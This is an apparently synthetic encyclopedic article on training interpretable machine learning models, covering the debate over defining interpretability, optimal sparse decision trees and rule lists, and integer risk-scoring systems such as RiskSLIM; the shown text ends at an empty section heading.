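# Training models to be interpretable: sparsity, monotonicity and decomposability

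## Interpretability as a constraint on training

An interpretable machine learning model is one that its designers have restricted so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. They usually impose the restrictions during training, when a computer fits the model to past cases. Some of these models are short enough for a doctor or a judge to memorise. Others are neural networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. The main alternative is to train a model without such restrictions and explain it afterwards. People disagree about whether that is good enough for decisions about illness, bail or parole, and much of the disagreement is about what the restrictions are and what drawbacks they have.

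Three common restrictions are sparsity, monotonicity and decomposability. A sparse model uses few elements, such as rules, nonzero weights or features (the recorded facts about a case). In a monotonic model, the prediction never falls, or never rises, as one chosen input increases and the others stay fixed. For example, a rise in income alone cannot lower a credit score. A decomposable model splits into parts that a person can understand separately and then combine by a simple rule, such as addition.

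### The training objective

A model is a function, $f$, that takes the description of a case and returns a prediction. To train one, a developer chooses a class of candidate functions, such as all decision trees that use certain features. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which each route ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. The developer also chooses a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the known outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average over the training cases is the error rate. An algorithm then looks for the candidate with the lowest average loss, regardless of whether a person can read it.

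The training loss rarely captures everything people want from a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability to this gap. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a number to minimise. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the gap incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can measure, such as the noise in an estimate of a missile's position. If a clinical system's objective omits adherence, the system may choose a treatment that controls cholesterol very well but that patients will not keep taking, and engineers cannot measure the resulting harm. A person who can see how the model works has some chance of noticing the problem.

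Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, did much to formulate interpretability as a constraint. She came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed version of the data, and that larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding what was wrong with the data and processing it again.

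Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, write the typical training problem as

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\mathrm{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{InterpretabilityConstraint}(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of candidate models and $n$ is the number of training examples. Each $z_i$ is one example, which in classification is a pair of features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The sum divided by $n$ is the average loss from before. The penalty is a number that grows as the model gets harder to interpret, and $C$ sets its weight relative to the loss. The constraint is a condition that $f$ must meet to be a candidate. When $C$ is zero and there is no constraint, this is ordinary training.

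A penalty is a soft constraint, which worsens the objective value of an undesired model but leaves it available, while a hard constraint removes the model from consideration. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues that shares the survey's title, describes the hard version as "be sparse" and the soft one as "be sparse if it doesn't sacrifice accuracy". The second description slightly understates the penalty's effect, since with any $C$ above zero the search will give up some training accuracy whenever the reduction in penalty is larger.

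Suppose the penalty is the number of rules in the model and $C$ is 0.01. A model with five rules gets 200 of 1,000 training cases wrong, so its total is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A sixth rule that corrects 15 of the errors brings the total down to 0.185 + 0.06 = 0.245, so the search keeps it. If the sixth rule corrects only five errors, the total rises to 0.255 and the search drops it. An additional rule lowers the total only if it corrects more than ten errors, or one percentage point of training error. A hard limit of five rules would exclude the sixth rule even if it corrected a hundred errors.

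The same arithmetic limits the size of the whole model. With two possible outcomes, a single rule that always predicts the more common one is wrong at most half the time, so its total is at most 0.51. A model with more than 51 rules would have a higher total even if it made no errors. The value of $C$ therefore matters a good deal. A developer can choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on cases held back from fitting, or by asking the model's users how much accuracy they would trade for a shorter model.

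Whether training penalises extra rules or bans them makes little difference to what can be checked afterwards, because anyone can count the rules in the finished model. The choice matters more for restrictions on how a model behaves. A penalty on predictions that fall where they should rise detects violations only at the points the training procedure examines, so it may miss violations for a new patient. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that compare the two approaches using its own restrictions. The restrictions held for every input when they were built into the model's structure, but only approximately, and only on data like the training data, when they were added to the loss.

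The survey also counts the choice to fit a decision tree as an interpretability constraint, since it rules out every function of another form. Solving the optimization problem exactly does not guarantee a usable model. Rudin and colleagues recommend producing many models that satisfy the known constraints and letting domain experts choose among them, even at a slight loss in the objective. The developer can then use the experts' reasons for preferring one model to work out what the penalty should have measured.

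Nobody in this literature wants the extra terms in every model. The survey exempts advertising and decisions that a person can check and correct afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt postal-code sorting and, more surprisingly, aircraft collision avoidance, because long study and real use have earned trust in the system even if it is imperfect. Rudin and her co-authors are stricter about self-driving cars, because a crash that no one could explain would be a problem however reliable the car's vision was.

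### Black boxes and kinds of data

A black box, in Rudin's usage, is a model that people cannot follow, either because its formula is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the formula would help only in the second case. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, tend to be too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts consult on bail, sentencing and parole, is secret, and only its designers know how it turns more than 130 inputs into a risk score.

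A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box that a second method produces after training. It is often a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs, and might show, for example, that the black box tends to predict default for people already behind on their credit. Rudin objects that such an imitation must differ from the original somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original redundant. An interpretable model needs no imitation because people can read the calculation that produces its predictions.

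The meaning of interpretability depends on the data. In tabular data, each feature means something by itself, such as age, number of past strokes, or whether the patient smokes. In raw data, a single pixel of a photograph or bit of a sound recording means nothing by itself. Interpretability for tabular data usually includes sparsity, but sparsity makes little sense for photographs. A classifier that used only four pixels would be very sparse, yet nobody would feel they understood it. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer a network that compares parts of a picture with known examples, or one that keeps separate concepts in separate places inside the network.

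The survey also distinguishes full from partial interpretability. A model is fully interpretable if people can understand its whole calculation, as with a sparse decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. It is partially interpretable if they can understand only some of the calculation. The survey mentions a weaker case, in which people can understand individual predictions but not the model. It favors full interpretability for most tabular problems. Rudin describes a spectrum, with fully transparent models at one end and models under a single light restriction at the other. One such restriction is monotonicity, the requirement that the output rise with one of the inputs. Monotonicity on its own may therefore add little interpretability, because a network with a million weights can satisfy it and still be unreadable in every other respect.

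### Why the list of criteria stays open

Rudin's survey defines an interpretable model as one that obeys "a domain-specific set of constraints" that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for humans to understand. Sparsity, monotonicity and decomposability are three possible constraints. The survey also lists reasoning from past cases, separation of concepts inside a network, conformity with the laws of physics, preferences for certain variables, and any other constraint relevant to the domain.

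The definition of interpretability is deliberately left open, by analogy with predictive performance, which has no single measure either. Practitioners choose among accuracy, precision, recall, AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) and a dozen others, depending on the problem, and nobody thinks the field is confused because of this. In their slides, Rudin and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a complete definition of interpretability should perhaps define predictive performance first.

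The analogy between interpretability and performance is good, but only performance has exact formulas. Two people who compute the AUC of one model on one dataset get the same number, while there is no formula for "more easily understood by humans". A developer can pick an exact penalty to stand in for it, but optimizing the objective does not show whether that penalty was the right choice. Lipton raised this problem in 2016, writing that papers declared their models interpretable as if it were an axiom, and that without a definition such claims risked being only "quasi-scientific".

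### The dispute over definition

A decision tree with 500 leaves might predict from a patient's record whether they will return to hospital within a month. The tree contains 499 yes-or-no questions, each about something a nurse would recognise, such as age or blood pressure. If the tree is well balanced, the prediction for any one patient uses at most nine of them, because nine questions can separate up to 512 groups.

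On Rudin's view, the answer depends on what the hospital needs. If staff must memorize the model, as practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice often must according to the survey, 499 questions are far too many. If software applies the tree and staff want only the reasons for one patient's result, nine answered questions explain that prediction decently, and the tree looks like the weaker case in which people understand predictions without understanding the model. Her objective would seldom produce such a tree anyway. A penalty of 0.01 per leaf rules it out, by the arithmetic above. A penalty of 0.0001 per leaf makes it possible, but a leaf then needs to correct only one training case in 10,000 to stay, so the penalty has almost no effect.

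Lipton thinks the word "interpretability" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable, in his usage, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This differs slightly from splitting a model into parts that add up, though the two often go together. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the features, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for deep networks.

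The hospital tree scores differently on decomposability, algorithmic transparency and simulatability. It is decomposable because its questions have plain meanings. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on the method that built it, not on its 500 leaves. Lipton allowed for two subtypes of simulatability because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf. The hospital tree easily passes when judged by path length but fails when judged by total size. Lipton concluded that trees, rule lists and linear models are not interpretable by nature, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

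He was also wary of decomposability. Each weight in a linear model seems to describe the world directly, but its meaning can depend on the other features in the model, and its sign can change when those features change. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still uses his three notions as its taxonomy and makes ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. The limit has to be tight to be useful, since a cap of nine questions would allow the whole hospital tree.

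Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They conclude that testing it has to involve humans, so they would decline to judge the tree from its shape. The most demanding test puts real users on the real task, for example by measuring whether doctors who have the tree catch more errors than doctors who don't. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. An experimenter might show them the tree and a patient's record and ask what the tree will predict, whether or not that prediction is correct, or what would have to change in the record to flip the prediction. The least demanding test uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of leaves.

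Most penalties in Rudin's objective are proxies of this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated them, but also for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They worry that people will use a proxy like sparsity for comparisons it cannot support, such as ranking a model with few features against one with few prototypes (stored examples to which some networks compare a new case). Counting a tree's leaves does not help with that ranking, nor does it show whether nurses can no longer follow the tree at the 50th leaf or the 500th.

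Two papers from 2026 argue that a general definition of interpretability is possible. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes four symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same under some change of representation. A user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must keep only the information the task requires. Its concepts must match the user's, so that its "red" is what the user calls red. It must also belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. On this account, sparsity, linearity and monotonicity are "not first principles" but features of whatever class suits a given user.

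Their example is a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two switches is on. No weighted sum behaves that way, so a student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce the model. A researcher who can also work with a line that has a bend in it can reproduce it, so the same model is interpretable to the researcher but opaque to the student.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, from an overlapping group of authors, followed in June with three symmetries instead of four. Concepts must align with the user's, predictions must depend on those concepts alone, and the model may combine them only in ways the user can follow. In that paper, Barbiero and colleagues criticise Rudin for treating sparsity as a central principle, arguing that it is only one constraint a modeller might choose. In support, they quote Rudin's own statement that sparsity is useful in some domains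 and not in others. Rudin also denies in her survey that sparsity and interpretability are the same thing, so the two sides disagree less about sparsity than the criticism suggests.

Under the symmetry papers' criteria, whether the hospital tree is interpretable depends on the user. It would fail for a nurse with ordinary limits of attention and could pass for a user with far more capacity; the June paper allows the "user" to be another AI system. That paper also requires the inputs to mean what people take them to mean, which leaf counts don't measure. Nothing in a decision tree ensures this; its builders assume it. If "prior admissions" in the database counts transfers between wards and the nurse takes it to count separate illnesses, a tree with five leaves misleads her as surely as one with 500.

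That adds something to Rudin's scheme, and the requirement to state for whom a model is interpretable is useful. The claim to have replaced domain-specific judgement with a universal definition is harder to accept, because the January paper takes the user's class of manageable models as given. Rudin leaves that class to the domain, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want to measure it. Once somebody has supplied the class, a mathematician can check a model against it without consulting anyone. But whether a particular nurse's class includes trees with 500 leaves depends on the nurse, and Barbiero and colleagues themselves assign such questions to user studies.

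## Sparsity in rule lists and decision trees

For models made of if-then statements, sparsity means few rules or few leaves. In a rule list, the user tries the statements in order, and the first one that applies gives the prediction. A hospital might use this list to predict whether a patient will be readmitted: if the patient had two or more admissions last year, predict readmission; otherwise, if the patient is over 80 and lives alone, predict readmission; otherwise, predict no readmission. This list, which has two rules and a default, is also a lopsided decision tree, and any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list with one rule per leaf. Rudin and colleagues recommend these models for tabular data whose features interact, as when high blood pressure signals a disease only in combination with the patient's sex and a previous stroke.

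The usual objective is a special case of the general one, with the weight $C$ now written as $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$R(f)=\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f)$$

The size of a tree is its number of leaves, and the size of a rule list is its number of rules, not counting the default. The number of conditions in a rule doesn't affect the size, so "over 80 and lives alone" counts the same as "over 80".

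Many algorithms set a hard limit on depth, the number of questions on the longest path through the tree, instead of penalizing each leaf. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues note in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) that such algorithms tend to run faster but can return needlessly complicated trees, because they don't penalize extra leaves within the depth limit.

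### What greedy methods miss

The best-known way to grow a tree is CART, which Leo Breiman and his co-authors published in 1984. It starts with all the training cases, tries every question, and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups and their subgroups, then prunes the tree. CART is called greedy because it takes the best immediate split and never revises earlier ones.

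Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations of the switches are equally common. Knowing either switch alone leaves the odds at 50:50, so a greedy method gains nothing by splitting on it. The method instead splits first on a faulty sensor that matches the outcome 55% of the time, whatever the switches' positions, because that split does offer a gain. If it stops there because no further single split helps, it misclassifies 45% of cases. If it continues until it has split on both switches, it must do so on each side of the sensor split, which takes eight leaves. A tree that ignores the sensor classifies every case correctly with four leaves.

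Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit there are data on which a greedy tree is barely more accurate than chance while a better search finds a tree that is almost always right. In practice the gap is smaller. Rudin and colleagues compare CART with GOSDT, an algorithm that minimizes the objective above, on the small, classic benchmark Monk 2. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.44% of test cases correctly, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and classified 73.15% correctly. This gap of 3.7 percentage points is wider than usual. The studies that Babbar and colleagues cite put the average difference between greedy and optimal trees at one to two points, though it reached ten on some datasets.

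Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, which has no overall objective, and that a good tree may exist even when CART fails to find one. When a greedy method gives a poor result, nobody can tell whether the cause is the tree's small size or a poor search.

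### Branch and bound

Finding the best tree means comparing whole trees, and there are far too many to try one at a time. Branch and bound rules out large families of models without building them. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) applied it to rule lists in an algorithm called CORELS.

CORELS starts from a stock of candidate rules and builds lists from the top. The opening part of a list, without a default, is a prefix. Since the first rule that applies decides the case, nothing added later can change the prediction for a case that the prefix has already caught, so the prefix's errors are permanent. At best, the rest of the list gets every remaining case right. If a prefix has $K$ rules and misclassifies a share $e$ of all the training cases, every list that begins with it therefore satisfies

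$$R \ge e+\lambda K.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and a prefix of three rules already misclassifies 12% of the cases. Every list that begins with this prefix must score at least 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. If the algorithm has already found a list that scores 0.14, such as one with four rules and 10% errors, it can discard the prefix and every list that begins with it. With 100 candidate rules, this eliminates 884,640 six-rule lists, along with all the shorter and longer ones.

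The same reasoning sometimes saves work on a prefix that passes the test. A three-rule prefix with 10.5% errors has a bound of 0.135, which is below 0.14. But any further rule raises the bound to at least 0.145, so the algorithm only has to check the list made up of those three rules and the default.

CORELS also shortens its search by comparing different orders of the same rules. Two rules together catch the same cases in either order, so they leave the same cases for later rules, and the best continuation is the same for both orders. CORELS therefore keeps only the order with fewer errors. Six rules can be ordered in 720 ways, and Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step.

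The search ends when the algorithm has examined or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list found is optimal. On data with hundreds of rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds but took up to about ten minutes to prove it optimal. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and the candidate rules, so it does not guarantee that the list will do best on new cases.

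The penalty also sets a minimum size for a leaf. Like the extra rule in the previous section, an extra leaf has to correct at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases to offset its penalty. It cannot correct more cases than it holds, so every leaf in an optimal tree holds at least that share. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 1,000 patients, an algorithm can reject any question that would split off fewer than ten patients, without checking their outcomes. The same argument applies to rule lists, and Angelino and colleagues credit the bound to earlier work by Rudin and Ertekin.

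### From lists to trees

A rule list grows only at its end, while a tree can grow at any leaf, so there are many more possible trees than rule lists. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) adapted the CORELS approach to trees and described the result as the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on yes-or-no features. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) followed with GOSDT in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*.

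In this work, a partly grown tree has some leaves that the algorithm has decided not to split and others that it may still split. The errors in the finished leaves are permanent, and at best the open leaves will end up with none. The lower bound is therefore the permanent errors plus $\lambda$ for each leaf so far, and the algorithm uses the same discard rule as CORELS.

GOSDT also breaks the problem into pieces, because once a question has divided the patients into two groups, the best tree for one group does not depend on the tree for the other. The algorithm can therefore keep a lower and an upper bound on the best score for each group and add them up to compare questions. Suppose the two groups created by a question about smoking cannot score below 0.05 and 0.06, which add up to 0.11. If the algorithm already has trees for the two groups created by a question about age, and these score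 0.10 together, it can rule out smoking as the best first question without finding the best tree for either smokers or non-smokers.

The same group of cases often turns up in several places, and GOSDT solves the subproblem for it only once. It identifies a subproblem by the cases it contains, whereas an earlier algorithm, DL8.5, used the answers that led to it. If everyone over 65 in the data draws a pension and nobody else does, "over 65" and "draws a pension" lead to the same subproblem, so one solution serves for both. This helps most with measurements such as age, where neighbouring cut-offs select nearly the same people.

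Misclassification error is a poor loss when the outcome is rare. If 0.5% of patients have a disease and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a single leaf that classifies everyone as healthy scores 0.015. Any tree with two or more leaves has a leaf penalty of at least 0.02, so the provably optimal tree under this objective classifies every patient as healthy. Lin and colleagues let the user choose other losses, including AUC and versions of accuracy that give more weight to missed cases.

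### Measurements as yes-or-no questions

Most of these algorithms accept only yes-or-no features, so a measurement such as age must be converted into a set of questions. If the patients in the data are 61, 64 and 70 years old, the questions are "over 62.5?" and "over 67?", one for each midpoint between neighbouring values. No other cut-off would divide these patients in a new way, so the conversion loses nothing.

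But it can produce an enormous number of features. McTavish and colleagues report that a set of records on American defendants went from 7 features to 134, and a Dutch set on reoffending from 9 to 53,890. A full search over $k$ yes-or-no features with a depth limit of $d$ has on the order of $(2k)^d$ subproblems in the worst case. At depth three, that is about 19 million for the American records and more than a quadrillion for the Dutch ones.

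A popular shortcut, bucketization, skips any cut-off between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. This can reduce accuracy, because a cut-off between two sick patients may make a later split on a different feature more useful, even if it doesn't separate sick from healthy patients at that point. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features on which the best tree reached 93.5% training accuracy with all the cut-offs and 92.2% with bucketization. Three different algorithms produced the same two figures.

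Other methods search for cut-offs directly in the measurements. Quant-BnB, from 2022, computes bounds for ranges of cut-offs so that it can discard a whole range at once, but Babbar and colleagues note that it works only for trees up to three questions deep. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends this line of work to finding many good trees. It describes a 2025 successor to Quant-BnB whose bounds are looser but faster to compute.

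### Faster searches

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that optimal tree methods could handle at most thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features if the search had to finish in about ten minutes. They said they aimed to match the speed of CART.

McTavish and colleagues got closer by using a black box as a guide. They first trained a boosted model, which adds up the votes of many small trees, and used it to make three guesses:

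- They kept only the cut-offs that the boosted model used, then removed the least important ones until its training performance dropped.
- They guessed a maximum depth, usually between two and five.
- They took the boosted model's error rate on each group of cases as an estimate of the best a tree could do there, and let the search move on once a subtree matched it.

In the comparison, the guessed cut-offs made training orders of magnitude faster and changed accuracy little. Without them, GOSDT and DL8.5 hit a 30-minute time limit or ran out of memory at 125 gigabytes. On the American records, one search limited to depth three took half a second and found a seven-leaf tree with 68.9% test accuracy. Raising the limit to five increased the time to 35 seconds and produced a nine-leaf tree with 69.6% accuracy.

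The guesses can be wrong, but for a given set of cut-offs and a given depth, the guessed error rates can raise the tree's objective above the optimum by at most the share of cases that the boosted model gets wrong and the optimal tree would get right. The algorithm still fits the tree to the recorded outcomes, and the hospital or court would use the tree itself, so the tree is not a post-hoc explanation of the boosted model.

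Babbar and colleagues gave up the certificate of optimality for more speed. They noticed that in near-optimal trees, the splits close to the leaves tend to be the ones a greedy method would choose, while greedy splits near the root do more harm. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches the top of the tree thoroughly, assuming that greedy splits will complete it, and then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, with trees up to five questions deep, SPLIT took about 10 seconds where GOSDT took about 1,000. A simpler variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead at each step and took about one second. With a small leaf penalty, both algorithms' trees came within about 0.001 of the optimal objective.

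That optimum holds only for a reduced set of cut-offs, because both SPLIT and GOSDT used guessed cut-offs in the main experiments. Babbar and colleagues checked the effect on samples of 2,000 cases from four datasets. Using all 3,000–5,000 features instead of 40–60 made almost no difference to the training objective. They did not check the larger datasets, which would have had around 100,000 features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reworked LicketySPLIT as part of a search for whole sets of good trees, and that search often takes less time than one run of the original code.

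Deeper trees remain difficult. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that an exact search that runs out of time typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree, which can be worse than a greedy one. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, avoid this by solving a series of smaller problems. Their method, Adaptive STreeD, selects 20 promising yes-or-no features and merges cases with the same answers and outcome into one weighted record. It finds the best tree for those features, keeps the ones the tree uses, and replaces the others with new candidates. They tested it on five datasets of up to 786,363 cases and 758 yes-or-no features, with a 600-second time limit.

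| Depth limit | Adaptive STreeD, median seconds | Search over all features, median seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.38 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 12.70 | 98.48 |
| 4 | 17.84 | 607.11 |
| 5 | 42.08 | no tree |
| 6 | 94.91 | no tree |
| 7 | 223.94 | no tree |

Where both methods returned a tree, their training accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in 60 of 75 comparisons. Tu and Fan's method proves optimality only for the features currently under consideration, so it is unknown how far the deeper trees are from the best possible. The experiments also maximized accuracy under a depth limit, with no penalty per leaf, so a tree of depth seven could have up to 128 leaves. Average test accuracy peaked at depth three, four or five on every dataset.

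### Whether fewer leaves are easier to understand

All this effort assumes that people can follow only small trees. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven plus or minus two items at once. That limit is relevant to a doctor who has to use the model from memory, but it is less clear why it should apply to a tree printed on a card, which she can read one question at a time. It is also unclear what counts as an item. A list of three rules with four conditions each has 12 conditions to remember, but the objective penalizes it for only three rules.

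Experiments with users give better support. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Piltaver and others that found a strong correlation between sparsity and comprehension, and a 2018 study by Zhou and others in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Participants in the 2018 study also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. An eight-leaf tree is three questions deep if balanced and seven deep if shaped like a rule list, so a tight depth limit could exclude the shape these users preferred. But ratings are weaker evidence than a test of whether people can use the tree, and neither finding shows how many leaves a tree can have before people lose track.

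Elomaa in 1994 and Freitas in 2014 objected that a model can be too simple. Rudin and colleagues quote the claim that people are "mentally opposed to too simplistic representations of complex relations". A loan officer may understand a two-rule model and still refuse to use it because it ignores things she knows to matter. Rudin and colleagues accept the point, and suggest that a lender might prefer to combine several small models, such as one for credit history and another for past defaults. They also argue that an interpretable model should let people decide whether to trust it, and that distrust is a legitimate result. The objection counts against treating the shortest model as the best, though it does not show that short models are hard to understand. If the loan officer is right about what the model leaves out, a slightly lower $\lambda$ may be worth the extra leaves.

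A large tree can be hard to understand even when each prediction has a short explanation. In the 500-leaf hospital tree from the previous section, staff can use the nine answers behind a prediction to explain it and check for typing errors, but those answers don't show what would have happened if one had been different. Changing the first answer sends the patient into the other half of the tree, which has about 250 leaves and may contain none of the questions already answered. Checking whether the tree treats older patients reasonably also requires reading much more of it. A limit on depth keeps individual explanations short, while a penalty for each leaf also keeps these broader questions about the tree manageable.

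## Sparsity in scoring systems

A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small integer weights. Each feature that applies to a case adds or subtracts a few points, and a table converts the total into a risk. Rule lists and decision trees instead sort cases into groups and give every case in a group the same prediction. In a scoring system, sparsity means few nonzero weights, since a feature with a weight of zero drops out of the sum.

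People built such scores by hand long before computers could fit them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace them back to at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and background, and used the total to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole. He counted every factor equally, and some people still use the name "Burgess method" for giving each chosen feature one point.

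### From points to a probability

CHADS₂, a well-known medical example, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts chose its features and points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over add one point each, and a past stroke adds two. An 80-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke therefore has four points. The estimated risk is 1.9% for no points, 4.0% for two, 8.5% for four and 18.2% for six.

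A logistic function produces this kind of table:

$$s=\sum_j w_jx_j,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+s)/m}}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ applies and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is the number of points for that feature, and $s$ is the total. The constant $w_0$ sets the risk for someone with no points, and $m$ sets the effect of each point. Each extra point multiplies the odds (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event) by $e^{1/m}$. In the CHADS₂ table, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so $m$ is about 2.5.

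### Learning the points from data

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, replaced the panel of experts with an optimization problem. Their method, RiskSLIM, fixes $m$ at 1 and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w_0+s_i)}\right)+\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened to person $i$ and −1 if it didn't, and $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, leaving out $w_0$. As with trees, $\lambda$ is the price of one more element. Each weight must be an integer from a range that the user picks, such as −10 to 10. Ustun and Rudin used −5 to 5 in their experiments.

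The first term is the logistic loss, which depends on the predicted risk. For a patient who has a stroke, the loss is 0.11 if the model put the risk at 90%, 0.69 if it put it at 50%, and 4.6 if it put it at 1%. Minimizing this loss favours calibrated scores, meaning that about 10% of patients with a stated risk of 10% have a stroke. SLIM, an earlier method from Ustun and Rudin, instead minimizes the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions, so its totals do not convert into probabilities.

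Users can add their own hard constraints. They might allow at most three cut-offs for age, or require the score to include high blood pressure if it includes sex. If they know how many features they want, they can make that a hard limit and set $\lambda$ close to zero. Ustun and Rudin did this in their experiments, with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$.

With 36 features to choose from, there are about 38 billion ways to pick five and give each a nonzero integer weight between −5 and 5.

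### Why rounding a logistic regression fails

The traditional shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, which uses the same loss but allows fractional weights, and then round the weights. Suppose five yes-or-no features get the weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6. These round to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the first four features no longer affect the score. Before rounding, a patient with only those four features scored 1.6, the same as a patient with only the fifth. After rounding, the first patient scores 0 and the second scores 2.

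If the developer multiplies the weights by 2.5 before rounding, they become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and rounding doesn't change them. But the developer has to divide the total by 2.5 before applying the logistic function. With $w_0$ at zero, a patient with only the fifth feature should have a risk of 83%. Without the division, the score of 4 gives 98%.

Real weights are rarely close to whole numbers, and the regression can make the model worse even before rounding. To get few features, developers often penalize the total size of the weights, which sets some of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. The shrinking has already increased its loss, and rounding the weights to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 increases it further.

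Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts with RiskSLIM on six datasets, limiting each model to five features. The table shows test results for two of the datasets, one used to predict incomes above $50,000 from census records and the other to detect spam e-mails. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

| Method | Income: calibration error | Income: AUC | Spam: calibration error | Spam: AUC |
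|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest integer | 10.5% | 0.787 | 15.0% | 0.620 |
| Rescale so the largest weight is 5, then round | 19.5% | 0.813 | 29.5% | 0.875 |
| One point per feature | 25.4% | 0.814 | 33.4% | 0.861 |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust each, keep the best | 3.1% | 0.854 | 16.3% | 0.913 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.6% | 0.854 | 11.7% | 0.928 |

Rescaling and single points damage calibration much more than ranking, so a developer who checks only the AUC may miss the damage. Checking only calibration can also mislead. On a set of marketing calls, simple rounding removed every feature and gave everyone a risk of 11.9%. Calibration looked excellent because the true rate was 11.3%, but the score was useless for ranking people.

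The fourth row shows a stronger competing method, also designed by Ustun and Rudin. It adjusts each rounded score by changing one weight at a time for as long as the loss falls. On the income data, it matched RiskSLIM's AUC. Careful rounding of many models can therefore recover much of what simple rounding loses, but it gives no proof of how good the result is.

### Cutting planes on the integer lattice

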